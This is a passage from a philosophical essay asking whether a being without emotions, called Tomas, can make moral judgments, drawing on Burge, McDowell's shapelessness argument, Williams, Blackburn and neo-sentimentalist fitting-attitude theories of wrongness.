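That is a fair criticism of Brink, but externalists can use the blind woman too. Anyone who thinks she believes strawberries are red, and merely has an unusual way of finding out, will say the same about Patrick and his obligation. Bromwich traces the deadlock to two conceptions of understanding. Externalists assume that people understand a moral concept if they can tell what it applies to, while internalists assume that people who understand a moral judgment are moved by it. The example can't settle the dispute, because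 our verdict on it depends on which assumption we already hold.

Svavarsdóttir tried to break the deadlock by arguing that internalists bear the burden of proof. To explain Patrick's case, they have to exclude, in every possible circumstance, the reasonable hypothesis that he is sincere and unmoved. Bromwich replies by giving Patrick a twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does so. Here externalists have to exclude the hypothesis that Patricia's judgment was bound to motivate her, so each side has a hypothesis to exclude. But I-can't-be-bothered cases like Patrick's still seem more telling, because internalists claim that a sincere and unmoved judge is impossible, which needs more support than the claim that one is possible.

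Smith had an independent argument for internalism. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too. If such a person plans to vote for one party and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for another, she will want to vote for the second. Internalists can explain this change by the judgment itself. Externalists have to suppose that good people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought this was the wrong desire and called it a fetish, since good people care about their friends, their children and honesty, and not about doing right as such. This seems too harsh. A man who has just been convinced that eating meat is wrong might stop because he wants to do the right thing, and come to care about the animals only later.

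Tomas could pass Smith's test without feeling any emotion if he refused a supplier's free samples as soon as someone persuaded him that accepting them was wrong. To use the example of the blind woman against Tomas, a sentimentalist must add that emotion does for WRONG what sight does for RED. Smith, as a rationalist, did not believe this.

The woman in Smith's example is also blind from birth. Someone who loses her sight at forty keeps her colour concepts, and many amoralists are more like her than like Smith's blind woman. Bromwich mentions Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, a character from the Marquis de Sade. She had a good upbringing and a keen moral sense until a pair of libertines corrupted her. She still calls charity "good", but it now repels her. It is much harder to believe that Eugenie has lost the concept GOOD than that a lifelong amoralist never had it.

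### Thinking with a concept one only partly grasps

Bromwich supports internalism with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as well as anyone but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects. He admits that people have sat on a few, but thinks most would collapse if anyone tried. Because Albert sorts sofas correctly yet misunderstands what they are, Bromwich concludes that correct sorting is not enough for understanding, in morals or anywhere else.

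The example does show that, but Burge's own use of it relied on the fact that Albert's strange theory is about *sofas*. If Albert didn't have the concept SOFA, he would be talking about something else rather than being wrong about sofas. So Albert thinks with a concept he doesn't fully understand, as the borrower did when she worried about her "subordinated" loan.

Burge had already argued that this is possible in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that he has it in his wrists and fingers, that it is painful, and that his father had it too. One day he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor answers that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

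We would naturally say that the patient believed he had arthritis in his thigh and that his belief was false. Burge then asked us to imagine that the patient has the same body, experiences and habits, but grew up among people who use the word "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh as well as for diseases of the joints. When this patient says that he has arthritis in his thigh, he may be right, and he isn't thinking about arthritis. Since nothing inside the patient differs between the two situations, Burge concluded that what people think depends partly on how others around them use words.

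On this view, Smith's blind woman can believe that strawberries are red. She uses "red" with its ordinary meaning, and she would accept correction from sighted people, who can tell her when her device has broken. For the same reason, Tomas can believe that the theft was wrong, and his belief would be about the theft, not Ruth's opinion of it.

The doctor can improve the patient's understanding of arthritis by telling him what he was missing. If sentimentalists are right about WRONG, Ruth cannot do the same for Tomas, because no explanation will make him angry. He would always have to defer. But that doesn't seem to disqualify him, since plenty of people who will never understand what a quark is can still believe that protons contain quarks.

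It is less clear who the experts on wrongness are. Ruth may have strong feelings about euthanasia that her equally sensitive sister does not share, and no doctor can settle the matter. On Burge's account of expertise, which Bromwich summarizes, the most competent speakers are those who can draw distinctions, make a word's meaning more precise and offer counterexamples that other competent speakers accept on reflection. Tomas might be very good at this. If Ruth and her friends regularly changed their minds after talking to him, he would be one of the people others defer to, and it would be odd to say that he only borrows his concept from them. A sentimentalist might answer that his counterexamples persuade Ruth by changing how she feels about a case, so he still depends on feelings he doesn't have, just as a deaf composer depends on listeners to tell him whether a new chord works.

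McDowell would have denied that a person who is never moved has everything the virtuous person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that the virtuous person's conceptions of situations are "not so much as possessed except by those whose wills are influenced appropriately." But this claim is about a way of seeing a particular situation, not about having the concept WRONG. McDowell contrasted the virtuous person, for whom temptation has no pull, with a woman who stays faithful to her husband only by an effort of will. He thought the two see the situation differently. The woman still has the concept WRONG, since she resists temptation because she thinks infidelity would be wrong. So a person can have the concept without the virtuous person's way of seeing, and Tomas might be another example.

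Deference would be much harder if nobody had the feelings. Suppose first that everyone who could feel anger or guilt died out, and people like Tomas kept using the word "wrong". They could perhaps defer to the dead. Historians can think about a dye that no living person has seen, because they use its name as the dyers did. Sentimentalists could allow the same for "wrong", although the survivors would have nobody to correct them when a new kind of case arose.

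Suppose that nobody ever had the feelings, and that people used "wrong" for whatever broke their agreements or damaged their common projects. Burge's argument does not apply here, because these people have no one to defer to, so the word means whatever their own use makes it mean. McDowell could still say that some of what they do is wrong, just as he could say that their tomatoes are red even if they are all blind. But on a sentimentalist theory, none of them could think that anything they do is wrong. A rationalist would say that they could, as long as they recognized that there were reasons against certain acts regardless of what anyone wanted.

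### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson described a different kind of colour expert in 1982. Mary is a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour and vision, but she has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world on a black-and-white screen. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red, and he concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later gave up that conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about what Mary learns. David Lewis, for example, held that she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red and recognize it at a glance, but no new information.

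In her room, Mary seems able to think that tomatoes are red, since she has published papers about why they are. When she first sees one, she might say, "So that's what red looks like," and her surprise makes sense only if she could already think about red. Before that, she lacked a way of thinking about red that comes from seeing it.

Tomas could be a moral counterpart to Mary. Suppose he knows everything about the theft and its effects, and everything psychologists could discover about anger and guilt. Then a drug gives him ordinary emotions, and he thinks about the lodger again. If he said, "So that's what it's like to be angry with someone who has done wrong," then he had the concept all along and has learned something about anger. If he said, "Now I see what you all meant by 'wrong'," then he had been following other people's use of the word without having the concept. Both reactions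 are easy to imagine, and unlike in Mary's case, neither seems clearly more natural.

McDowell's distinction between causing a response and meriting it gives some support to the first. When Mary sees the tomato, she finds out how red things look, which is all there is to their looking red. When Tomas first feels angry with the lodger, he finds out how anger feels, but not that the lodger deserves it. People feel just as angry with someone like the baker, who has done nothing, so to judge that, Tomas still has to consider the deceit and the harm to the cleaner, which he could already do.

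A sensibility theorist will reply that Tomas could not consider them properly. On this view, anger makes the cleaner's helplessness stand out as calling for a response, and someone who has never felt angry will see it only as one fact among many. Lewis's account of Mary suggests a cautious version of this reply, in which Tomas would lack the ability to notice wrongs quickly and without working them out. He would then be a slow and sometimes clumsy judge, but a person can be slow to recognize something and still have the concept of it.

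### Understanding why an act is wrong

Even if Tomas can think that the theft was wrong, he may not understand why. According to Alison Hills's "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons for themselves, and do the same in similar cases. A woman who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend told her so may *know* that it is wrong, but she couldn't say whether eating oysters is wrong too.

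Tomas may do well by this standard. He can explain that letting the cleaner take the blame was worse than taking the money, because the landlady could afford the loss and the cleaner needed her job. If we change the story so that the landlady owed the lodger the money, he can say that the theft now looks less serious but the treatment of the cleaner looks just as bad. Hills thinks that a good person has the right feelings, but she does not count feelings among the abilities that make up understanding.

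Nathan Howard argued in "Sentimentalism about Moral Understanding" (2018) that moral understanding is at least partly something other than belief or knowledge. He started from the same puzzle about testimony. If a man visits his dying uncle only because his sister assures him that he ought to, he seems to deserve less credit than if he had seen for himself why he should go. Many philosophers say that he lacks moral understanding. Howard argues that a person can know that a certain fact is a moral reason to act and still not be in a position to act *for* that reason. If the sister told her brother that his uncle's loneliness is the reason to visit, he would know the reason, but the loneliness itself might still not move him. Howard thinks that an attitude with a sentimental element best explains what is missing.

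Howard's account fits the nephew well. He does not seem to lack an explanation of why loneliness matters, since he might be able to give a very good one and still go only because his sister said so. But Hills has the more natural account of a fraudster who has studied his victims carefully and can explain exactly why it is wrong to rob them. The fraudster seems to understand this and not to care, whereas Howard's account implies that he understands less than he appears to.

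Tomas needs less to have the concept than either account requires. Most people know that aspirin relieves pain without understanding why, and they still have the concept PAIN-RELIEVER. So even if Howard is right that nobody without sentiments can understand why theft is wrong, Tomas could still think that it is wrong.

### What the device measures

So far the blind woman's example has supported the case for Tomas as a moral judge, because it shows that a person can talk reliably about something she cannot experience. But her reliability comes from a device that measures light, and Tomas has no comparable device.

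Even for colour, building the device takes some help from people with normal sight. Two surfaces can reflect light quite differently and look the same to human eyes, so its builder has to group the measurements as human vision groups colours. Once the device works, the woman can use it without a sighted person's help. If she and a sighted friend disagree about the colour of a scarf, they can check the lighting, test the friend's eyes or try a second device, because the quantity they disagree about can be measured.

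There is no agreed physical quantity that does this for wrongness. Some utilitarians might suggest the amount of suffering an act causes, but whether that is what makes acts wrong is one of the main disputes in moral philosophy. If Tomas disagrees with Ruth about a new case, he can't take a measurement to find out which of them is right. McDowell doubted that an outsider could even predict how people would extend their evaluative words to new cases.

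Even a perfect prediction of people's anger would not be enough. A device that told Tomas how angry an act would make people would give a high reading for the innocent baker, because it would measure the anger an act elicits rather than the anger it merits. Basing the device on the feelings of well-informed people would avoid that error but not all others. McDowell insists that our conception of what values there are is "a work in progress", so even the best-informed people now alive probably feel no anger at some things that merit it. To do better than the device, Tomas would have to work out which of their feelings are mistaken by weighing reasons for and against anger, much as Ruth does when she wonders whether she has been unfair.

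## An observer who does not share the values observed

Suppose an observer, Petra, wants to learn when the members of a community will call an act cruel. She is not affectless, because she has fears and friendships of her own. But she doesn't care whether people get hurt or humiliated, and she doesn't try to see why anyone else cares. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell argued that such an observer could not extend the word to new cases, however many old ones she had studied. If he was right, Tomas may not even be able to match Ruth's verdicts, as he has done so far.

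CRUEL is a "thick concept", a term Bernard Williams introduced in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act cruel condemns it and also describes what sort of act it is, whereas calling it wrong does little more than condemn it. McDowell's example was a virtue, but Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, takes him to be discussing evaluative concepts in general, which would include WRONG.

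### McDowell's argument

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes and not beliefs. Many of them divide a thick concept into a neutral description, which settles what the concept applies to, and an attitude towards whatever fits the description. Allan Gibbard invented a tribe, the Kumi, to illustrate this. The Kumi call an act "gopa" when someone kills a member of another group in the face of danger, and then they glory in it. Anyone could learn to spot such killings without glorying in them. McDowell argued that real evaluative concepts are different:

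1. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, such as who was hurt or what the agent knew.
2. It does not follow that all cruel acts share a feature that someone could describe without using "cruel" or another evaluative word.
3. If CRUEL were a neutral description plus an attitude, cruel acts would share such a feature, and an observer could learn to recognize it in new cases without understanding why anyone minds cruelty.
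4. No observer could do that.
5. So CRUEL is not a neutral description plus an attitude.

A concept is "shapeless", in Simon Blackburn's term, if the things it applies to have no neutral feature in common that sets them apart from everything else. Those things can still have something in common. Cruel acts are all cruel, but on McDowell's view a person may have to understand cruelty to see why they belong together.

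### Six acts and a seventh

Suppose Petra has recorded what people say about six acts. Four of the acts are examples from the philosopher Margaret Little, whose discussion of cruelty Väyrynen quotes.

| Act | Does it hurt someone? | Does the agent mean it to hurt? | Do people call it cruel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man kicks a dog for barking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A guest teases a sensitive man about his stammer to amuse the others | Yes | No | Yes |
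| A woman forgets to invite her widowed sister to a party | Yes | No | Yes |
| A doctor performs a spinal tap | Yes | No | No |
| A coach tells a swimmer that she hasn't made the team | Yes | No | No |
| A boxer hits his opponent as hard as he can | Yes | Yes | No |

Petra first guesses that "cruel" means hurtful, but all six acts hurt someone. Then she tries "intended to hurt", which wrongly includes the boxer and leaves out the guest and the forgetful woman. She notices that the patient, the swimmer and the boxer's opponent all agreed to risk being hurt, while the dog, the man with the stammer and the sister did not. She concludes that an act is cruel if it hurts someone who has not agreed to the risk, a rule that fits every case she has.

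In the new case, an old man with dementia asks his nurse every morning where his wife is, and each time the nurse tells him truthfully that she is dead. He asked the question and wanted an answer, so Petra predicts that people will not call this cruel, but they do.

She could add an exception for people who will forget what they hear, but then she would be wrong about a nurse who told him once, on the day of the funeral, so that he could attend. She could add "unless there is a good reason to tell him", which might work, but "good reason" is itself evaluative. Croom describes the same difficulty with COURAGEOUS in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. If courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict, then a man who slaps the crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace is courageous. We can exclude him by adding that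 the determination must be appropriate, but only someone who already evaluates actions can tell what is appropriate.

Further details may keep changing whether an act is cruel or kind, indefinitely. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants some may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing it may be kinder after all.

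Petra's failure on the seventh act shows only that her hypothesis was wrong, and six acts is a small sample. McDowell claimed only that there *may* be no neutral pattern, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for a stronger claim in the later literature. In *Thick Evaluation* (2017), Kirchin concludes that McDowell's argument fails in its traditional form, though a weaker version has some attraction.

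R. M. Hare, one of the non-cognitivists McDowell had in mind, thought an outsider could succeed by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. McDowell's followers reply that the relevant resemblances are evaluative. The old man and the widowed sister might be alike in that somebody treated their pain as if it didn't matter, and seeing an act that way already involves seeing something bad about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) traces this disagreement to whether evaluative concepts are shapeless. If so, neither side can use Petra's prospects to persuade the other, since they disagree about what those prospects are.

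### Williams's observer

Williams accepted McDowell's argument, but he also described an observer who can predict how people will use an evaluative word without sharing their values. This observer is like an anthropologist studying people who call some behaviour "chaste". She has to "grasp imaginatively" the word's evaluative point, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. She imagines caring about what they care about, and asks what she would say then. A secular historian might become very good at telling what a seventeenth-century congregation would have called blasphemous, while thinking none of it was bad.

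The historian seems to have the concept BLASPHEMOUS. She can wonder whether a joke was blasphemous by the congregation's standards, and she can notice when a preacher stretches the word to cover his personal enemies. She will not call anything blasphemous in her own voice, because she rejects the values the word conveys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses such "objectionable" concepts, with LEWD and CHASTE as further examples. Refusing to apply a concept is different from lacking it, since people who object to the word "lewd" usually know what it means.

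If this is right, a person can have an evaluative concept without sharing the sentiments of those who apply it. This is a problem for Prinz's view that the concept is a disposition to feel, because the historian has no disposition to be outraged by blasphemy. A defender could reply that she has only a concept of the congregation's concept. But that reply makes it hard to explain how she could lose her faith, stop being outraged, and still understand the sermons as well as before.

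The historian has been outraged by other things, though, which may be why she can imagine outrage at a joke about the Trinity, much as someone who has seen other shades of blue can imagine Hume's missing shade. Tomas can't imagine it this way because he has never felt outrage at anything.

Tomas may not need feelings to get the nurse's case right. He can know that the old man grieves afresh every morning and has forgotten by noon what he was told, so the truth does the old man no good. If Tomas treats these facts as reasons for the nurse to answer differently, he will reach the community's verdict. Petra missed it because she was looking for a neutral feature and ignoring people's reasons. Even if McDowell's argument works, it shows only that an observer has to understand why people condemn cruelty. It doesn't settle whether that understanding requires feelings.

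McDowell's own support for the argument doesn't settle that question in favour of feeling. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, and held that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire when they learn the rule. If that is true, applying a rule to new cases always depends on acquired inclinations. But Tomas continues the series 2, 4, 6 as everyone else does, so these inclinations need not be emotions.

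Väyrynen's main objection leads to a similar conclusion. He argues that a concept can be impossible to capture in other terms even when it has nothing to do with values. Philosophers have struggled to define "horse" or "red" in other terms. Biologists classify some bodily structures by their form and function, and the same structure can persist when the genes and processes that produce it change. On his view, Petra's difficulty shows at most that nobody can reduce CRUEL to other concepts. People recognize horses without any special feeling, so a sentimentalist needs a further reason to think that recognizing cruelty requires one.

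### Blackburn's reply

Blackburn offered such a reason when he replied to McDowell in 1981, although he was mainly defending non-cognitivism. He argued that non-cognitivists can accept shapelessness, because there is no reason to expect the things that provoke a human reaction to have anything else in common. A family may laugh at a pun, a hat blowing into a pond and their uncle's way of saying "naturally". A visitor with no sense of humour would struggle to predict what they will laugh at next. These things are grouped together by the family's shared disposition to be amused, so the visitor's difficulty doesn't show that the family can detect a property of funniness that the visitor can't.

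On this view, Petra fails because she lacks the reaction that groups cruel acts together. A sentimentalist can also use this reaction to explain why members of the community agree about new cases without having a formula.

Olle Blomberg's reconstruction of McDowell's argument anticipates this reply. He takes McDowell to hold that non-cognitivists need the neutral description because they want to treat moral discussion as rational. The comparison with laughter suggests why they might need it. Nobody has made a mistake if the family stops finding puns funny, but most of us would think the community had become worse at recognizing cruelty if it stopped minding what the nurse does to the old man. To say so, Blackburn needs a standard for the reactions themselves. He thought non-cognitivists could have one, since people also have attitudes towards attitudes and can disapprove of callousness in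 others and in themselves.

Blackburn also distinguished understanding a moral word from having good moral standards. In a passage from 1984 that Väyrynen quotes, he wrote that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused." So someone who judges the seventh act wrongly might understand "cruel" but be callous. Members of the community also disagree about new cases, and we don't conclude that one side in every such dispute lacks the concept. This weakens any argument that Petra's mistakes show she lacks it.

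### Learning from a finite number of examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith rejected shapelessness altogether in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), a response to particularists such as Jonathan Dancy, who doubt that general principles can capture morality. Their main argument starts from the fact that everyone learns moral words from a limited number of examples and then applies them to new acts. If right acts had no descriptive features in common, the examples would give a learner no basis for calling one new act right and not another. But people do apply moral words to new acts, and others understand them, so they conclude that there must be a pattern.

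They also point out that moral verdicts closely follow descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she did wrong. Then we learn that she broke it to save a life, and we think she did right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original verdict.

The pattern may exist even if nobody can state it. Most people can tell whether a sentence in their own language is grammatical, but very few can say what rules it follows. So Petra's failure to find a formula doesn't rule out a pattern, and with enough examples she might learn it without being able to explain it. Whether a system trained on enormous numbers of human verdicts can do this is partly an empirical question.

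One answer to Jackson, Pettit and Smith is that the pattern may be visible only to people with the relevant sentiment. Children learn "cruel" with the help of their own reactions, not from descriptions alone. By the time a boy hears the word, he has flinched at a dog's yelp and cried because his friends left him out of a game. His reactions have already begun to group these things, and his mother's "that was cruel" gives him a name for the group. A few examples are enough for him because he already has these reactions. Petra hears the same examples but doesn't have the reactions.

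This is a good account of how children learn, but it doesn't show that there is no neutral pattern. The boy has a finite brain that responds to what he sees and hears. If he flinches at the yelp and not at the spinal tap, some difference between the two situations, or in what he believes about them, must explain why. An observer could in principle discover that difference. Her description might be extremely long, or she might have to mention the reaction itself, as in "acts that people with this upbringing flinch at". Väyrynen notes that a pattern too complex for language or thought would still be a pattern, so complexity alone doesn't make a concept shapeless. Sentimentalists might do better to claim only that people with the sentiment see the pattern at once and everyone else has to work it out. That would explain Petra's slow progress without implying that she could never succeed.

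Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argued that, because a word applies to something because of how that thing is, the things it correctly applies to must have something in common. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), Tsu denies that this gives us a compelling reason to reject shapelessness. McDowell's followers can agree that cruel acts have something in common, since they think those acts are all cruel. They deny only that an observer who doesn't understand cruelty could say what the acts have in common.

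### Predicting, extending and dissenting

An outsider who uses "cruel" successfully may be doing any of three things:

- Predicting: saying what members of the community will call cruel.
- Extending: working out whether a new act is cruel.
- Dissenting: arguing that the whole community is mistaken about what is cruel.

A prediction of what people will call cruel is correct if it matches what they say. Someone who extends the concept to a new case is correct only if the act really is cruel, and people can be wrong about that. Suppose everyone in a town thinks it cruel to tease the man with the stammer, but they have always mocked a deaf cobbler and see no cruelty in it. A new family arrives with a deaf daughter. Petra should predict that the town won't call it cruel to mock the daughter, but if she is extending the concept, she should say that it is cruel.

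McDowell sometimes treats predicting which acts people will call cruel and judging which acts are cruel as one ability, because he measures an outsider's mastery by whether she groups acts as competent users do. Väyrynen charitably assumes that the users are right in the cases under discussion. Without that assumption, shapelessness is less of an obstacle to prediction than it seems. Petra can stop looking for what the acts have in common and instead study whom the townspeople pity, whom they laugh at and what their parents taught them. She might learn to predict very accurately which acts they will call cruel while having no opinion about which acts are cruel.

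Her verdicts would then be what Hare called inverted-commas judgments in *The Language of Morals* (1952). For example, an atheist who tells a visitor that it would be "sinful" to whistle in the chapel may mean only that the congregation would say so. Hare thought that someone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something accepts an instruction to do it. The atheist's judgment is missing that acceptance, not a feeling. Tomas, who has a settled policy of not stealing, could accept such an instruction without feeling anything.

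Dissent is a good test of whether someone is using moral words in inverted commas, only to report what others think, because a report of the town's opinions cannot contradict them. But an outsider can appear to dissent when she is only pointing out an inconsistency. Petra could tell the townspeople that, by their own standards, they ought to object to mocking the cobbler too. She can say this without sharing those standards, just as someone who doesn't care who wins a game of chess can still point out a bad move.

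Suppose people think about what Petra said and, unexpectedly, resolve the inconsistency by deciding that teasing the man with the stammer isn't cruel either. Petra then only has to correct her notes. If Tomas tells them that they have gone from one mistake to two, he, unlike Petra, cannot be reporting their opinion.

When the observer calls an act cruel, he might be reporting the opinion of another group, such as people in the capital. To rule this out, we can ask whether he thinks they could be mistaken too. Someone who uses "cruel" in inverted commas always defers to some group's opinion, while someone making his own moral judgment can ask whether any group is right. Humeans may make one exception, since if wrongness is whatever impartial people would disapprove of, it makes no sense to ask whether impartial people are mistaken about it.

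A person can also dissent by rejecting a concept altogether. Gibbard suggested that if "gopa" implies "good", an outsider can deny that a killing is gopa by denying that it is good. Williams disagreed about a society so unreflective that its members have no general concept of goodness. For them, he thought, "gopa" does not imply "good", so an outsider who denies that the killing was good doesn't contradict what they said. This problem doesn't arise when Tomas and Ruth disagree about whether something is wrong, because both use the general word.

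Tomas doesn't need a record of dissent to make moral judgments of his own, since plenty of people make them without ever disagreeing with their neighbours about morals. It is enough if he can seriously consider whether everyone is mistaken. Even then, he might be using "wrong" for something other than wrongness. If he calls an act wrong whenever it causes more suffering than it prevents, he will often dissent, but a sentimentalist could say that he has changed the subject. Yet Ruth's utilitarian neighbour uses the same test, and when she says that Ruth's white lie was not wrong, we take the two of them to be disagreeing about the lie. Tomas's response to counterexamples would show that he is disagreeing with Ruth too. If she asks whether it would be fine to break a promise to a dead man whom nobody remembers, and he treats this as a possible objection to his view of what is wrong, he is doing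 what the neighbour does, though without her feelings.

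## A judge who knows which emotions fit but feels none

Tomas can argue with Ruth about what is wrong by arguing about which feelings are deserved. He can say, without feeling guilt or anger himself, that the lodger ought to feel guilty and that the cleaner has every right to be angry. On some sentimentalist theories, these claims are already moral judgments.

These theories descend from fitting-attitude accounts of value, on which a thing is good if a favourable attitude towards it is fitting. Franz Brentano proposed in 1889 that something is good if it is correct to love it, much as a statement is true if it is correct to believe it. He thought people get the idea of correct love from experiencing some of their own loves as correct, so someone who had never loved anything could not have it. In the 1940s, A. C. Ewing defined the good as the fitting object of a "pro attitude", which included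 liking, desire and admiration. He treated fittingness as a basic notion that people grasp by reason, and did not require the judge to have felt the attitude.

### Gibbard's norms for guilt and anger

Allan Gibbard gave an account of WRONG along these lines in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). It has three parts:

- Blame: someone is to blame for an act if it is rational for them to feel guilty about it and for others to be angry with them.
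- Wrongness: an act is wrong if it breaks a standard that a person in a normal state of mind would be to blame for breaking because they didn't care enough about it.
- Rationality: to call a feeling rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it.

Gibbard used "rational" to mean that a feeling makes sense, not that it is useful. His definition of wrongness allows an act to be wrong even when the person has an excuse. For example, a diabetic man whose blood sugar has dropped dangerously may shove a nurse who is trying to help him. It would make no sense to be angry with him, but the shove would still be wrong, because he would have been to blame if he had done it out of indifference while he was well.

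Gibbard's definition of rationality makes him an expressivist, meaning that he explains moral words by the states of mind they express and not by facts they report. When Ruth says it makes sense to be angry with the lodger, she is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit the anger, not describing those norms or her anger. To explain acceptance, Gibbard used Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, though many of them thought they should stop. Gibbard described such people as accepting a norm against hurting others while being in the grip of a norm of cooperation. On his account, people who accept a norm would avow it in open discussion, and the norm tends to govern what they do and feel.

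Gibbard also had to explain how people can reason with the word "wrong" when they aren't condemning anything. Ruth might say, "If the theft was wrong, helping with it was wrong," before deciding whether the theft was wrong. Gibbard's solution was to pair every complete description of the facts, *w*, with every complete set of norms, *n*. The sentence "Anger at the lodger is rational" holds at the pair (*w*, *n*) if *n* permits anger in the circumstances that *w* describes. Its content is the set of all pairs at which it holds. Ruth's conditional rules out every pair at which the theft was wrong and helping with it was not. Tomas can rule out the same pairs, and the procedure doesn't require him to feel anything.

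### A joke at a funeral

In 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson introduced the name "neo-sentimentalism" for a group of theories that included Gibbard's. Yao notes in *Priorities* (2024) that they also counted Blackburn, McDowell and Wiggins, and deliberately played down these philosophers' disagreements about metaphysics and meaning. All of these philosophers hold, roughly, that to think a remark funny is to think amusement an appropriate response to it.

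D'Arms and Jacobson saw that "appropriate" is ambiguous. Suppose a hearse breaks down on the way to the funeral of a man famous for his punctuality and arrives forty minutes late. The man's cousin whispers to another mourner, "He'd have walked." The joke is good, but the widow is sitting in front of them and laughing would be cruel. If the mourner is bad at keeping a straight face, he has an excellent reason not even to be amused. Yet this reason has no bearing on whether the joke is funny.

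The widow's presence is a reason not to be amused by the joke, but philosophers call it the wrong kind of reason because it has no bearing on whether the joke is funny. If it did, the joke would stop being funny when she sat down and become funny again when she left. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen made this problem famous in 2004 with the example of an evil demon who will torture you unless you admire him. The threat gives you an overwhelming reason to admire the demon, but it does not make him admirable.

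Neo-sentimentalists therefore need a narrower notion than appropriateness, which D'Arms and Jacobson call fittingness. An emotion presents its object as having certain features. Fear of a dog, for example, presents the dog as a threat. The fear is unfitting in shape if the dog is no threat, and unfitting in size if the dog is a small threat and the fear is enormous. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting from the fact that feeling it would be wrong or vicious.

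Tomas has never been amused, but he can sort many of these reasons by imagining that the consequences of the feeling change while its object stays the same. If the widow were at home, the mourner would no longer have this reason not to be amused, but the man's habits would still clash with his late arrival, so only the clash bears on whether the joke is funny.

This test is less helpful with a racist joke. According to Jonas Olson's 2023 review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, D'Arms and Jacobson think we can have reasons of fit to be amused by such a joke even though we have moral reasons not to be. *Against the Moralistic Fallacy*, a reply to them, agrees that some jokes are funny even when we have compelling moral reasons not to laugh, but argues that moral considerations sometimes explain why a person has no reason to be amused.

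Ruth and her friends would disagree about such a joke too, so Tomas's uncertainty about it would not show that he lacks the concept FITTING.

Tomas may do better with guilt. Suppose a lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. Most drivers would feel terrible guilt, and D'Arms and Jacobson think the driver is admirable for feeling it, although it does not fit, because he did nothing that merits it. Someone who had learned only which events make people feel guilty would get this case wrong, but Tomas can get it right by asking what the driver did.

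### Building WRONG from its parts

If neo-sentimentalists are right about what a moral judgment is, there is a simple argument that Tomas can make one:

1. To judge an act wrong is to judge that guilt is fitting for the person who did it and anger is fitting for others.
2. Anyone who has the concepts FITTING, GUILT and ANGER, and can combine them, can make that judgment.
3. A being can have the concepts GUILT and ANGER without having felt either emotion.
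4. A being can have the concept FITTING without having felt anything.
5. So a being without feelings can judge acts wrong.

Tomas already uses something like FITTING outside morality. He can see that a gambler's confidence doesn't fit the odds, or that a historian's conclusion doesn't fit her evidence. The argument is awkward for sentimentalists because it starts from their own definition. That definition makes emotion part of what moral judgments are about, so the judge may not need to feel any.

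### Knowing what anger is

Hume would have denied that someone who has never been angry can have the concept ANGER. In *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism*, Rossi and Tappolet make the milder claim that expertise in affective concepts clearly involves being able to feel the emotions. But people can have a concept without being experts on it. A marriage counsellor who has never been jealous may know what sets jealousy off, what it drives people to do and how it differs from envy. When a client is jealous of a man who turns out to be his wife's brother, the counsellor can tell him that his jealousy is unfounded. It would be strange to deny that she has the concept JEALOUSY.

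The counsellor has had other emotions, which probably help her to imagine jealousy. Tomas feels none, so he would have to rely entirely on what emotions do. D'Arms and Jacobson's own theory of emotion makes this easier. They hold that many emotions are best understood through a goal and a tendency to pursue it in direct and urgent ways. Fear's goal is to avoid a threat, and a frightened person may flee, freeze or kick and shout. Anger's goal is to retaliate. Tomas can understand goals and urges, so on this theory he can learn what distinguishes anger from fear without feeling either.

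Olson doubts that the theory covers every emotion. D'Arms and Jacobson admit that it is hard to find a goal for joy or sorrow, and Olson thinks it perverse to suggest that parents who are angry with their children typically want to retaliate. If Olson is right, Tomas could wrongly conclude from the theory that a father who shouts at his daughter for running into the road isn't angry with her, because the father doesn't want to retaliate. But D'Arms and Jacobson would be making the same mistake, even though they have presumably been angry many times.

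A defender of the experience requirement could say that Tomas understands what anger does but not what it is, just as someone might know everything a drug does without knowing its chemical structure. That would leave him with partial understanding, which is enough for deferential possession. To exclude him altogether, a sentimentalist must show that the thought "anger is fitting here" requires knowing how anger feels. The lorry driver's case suggests otherwise. To decide whether his guilt is fitting, we look at his speed and whether he could have seen the child. We don't consider how guilt feels, except perhaps when we ask how *much* guilt would be fitting.

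### Norms for feelings he doesn't have

On Gibbard's theory, Tomas must accept norms for guilt and anger, not just understand these emotions. A norm for anger seems to have nothing to govern in someone who never gets angry. He might sincerely avow the norm, but avowal is only part of acceptance.

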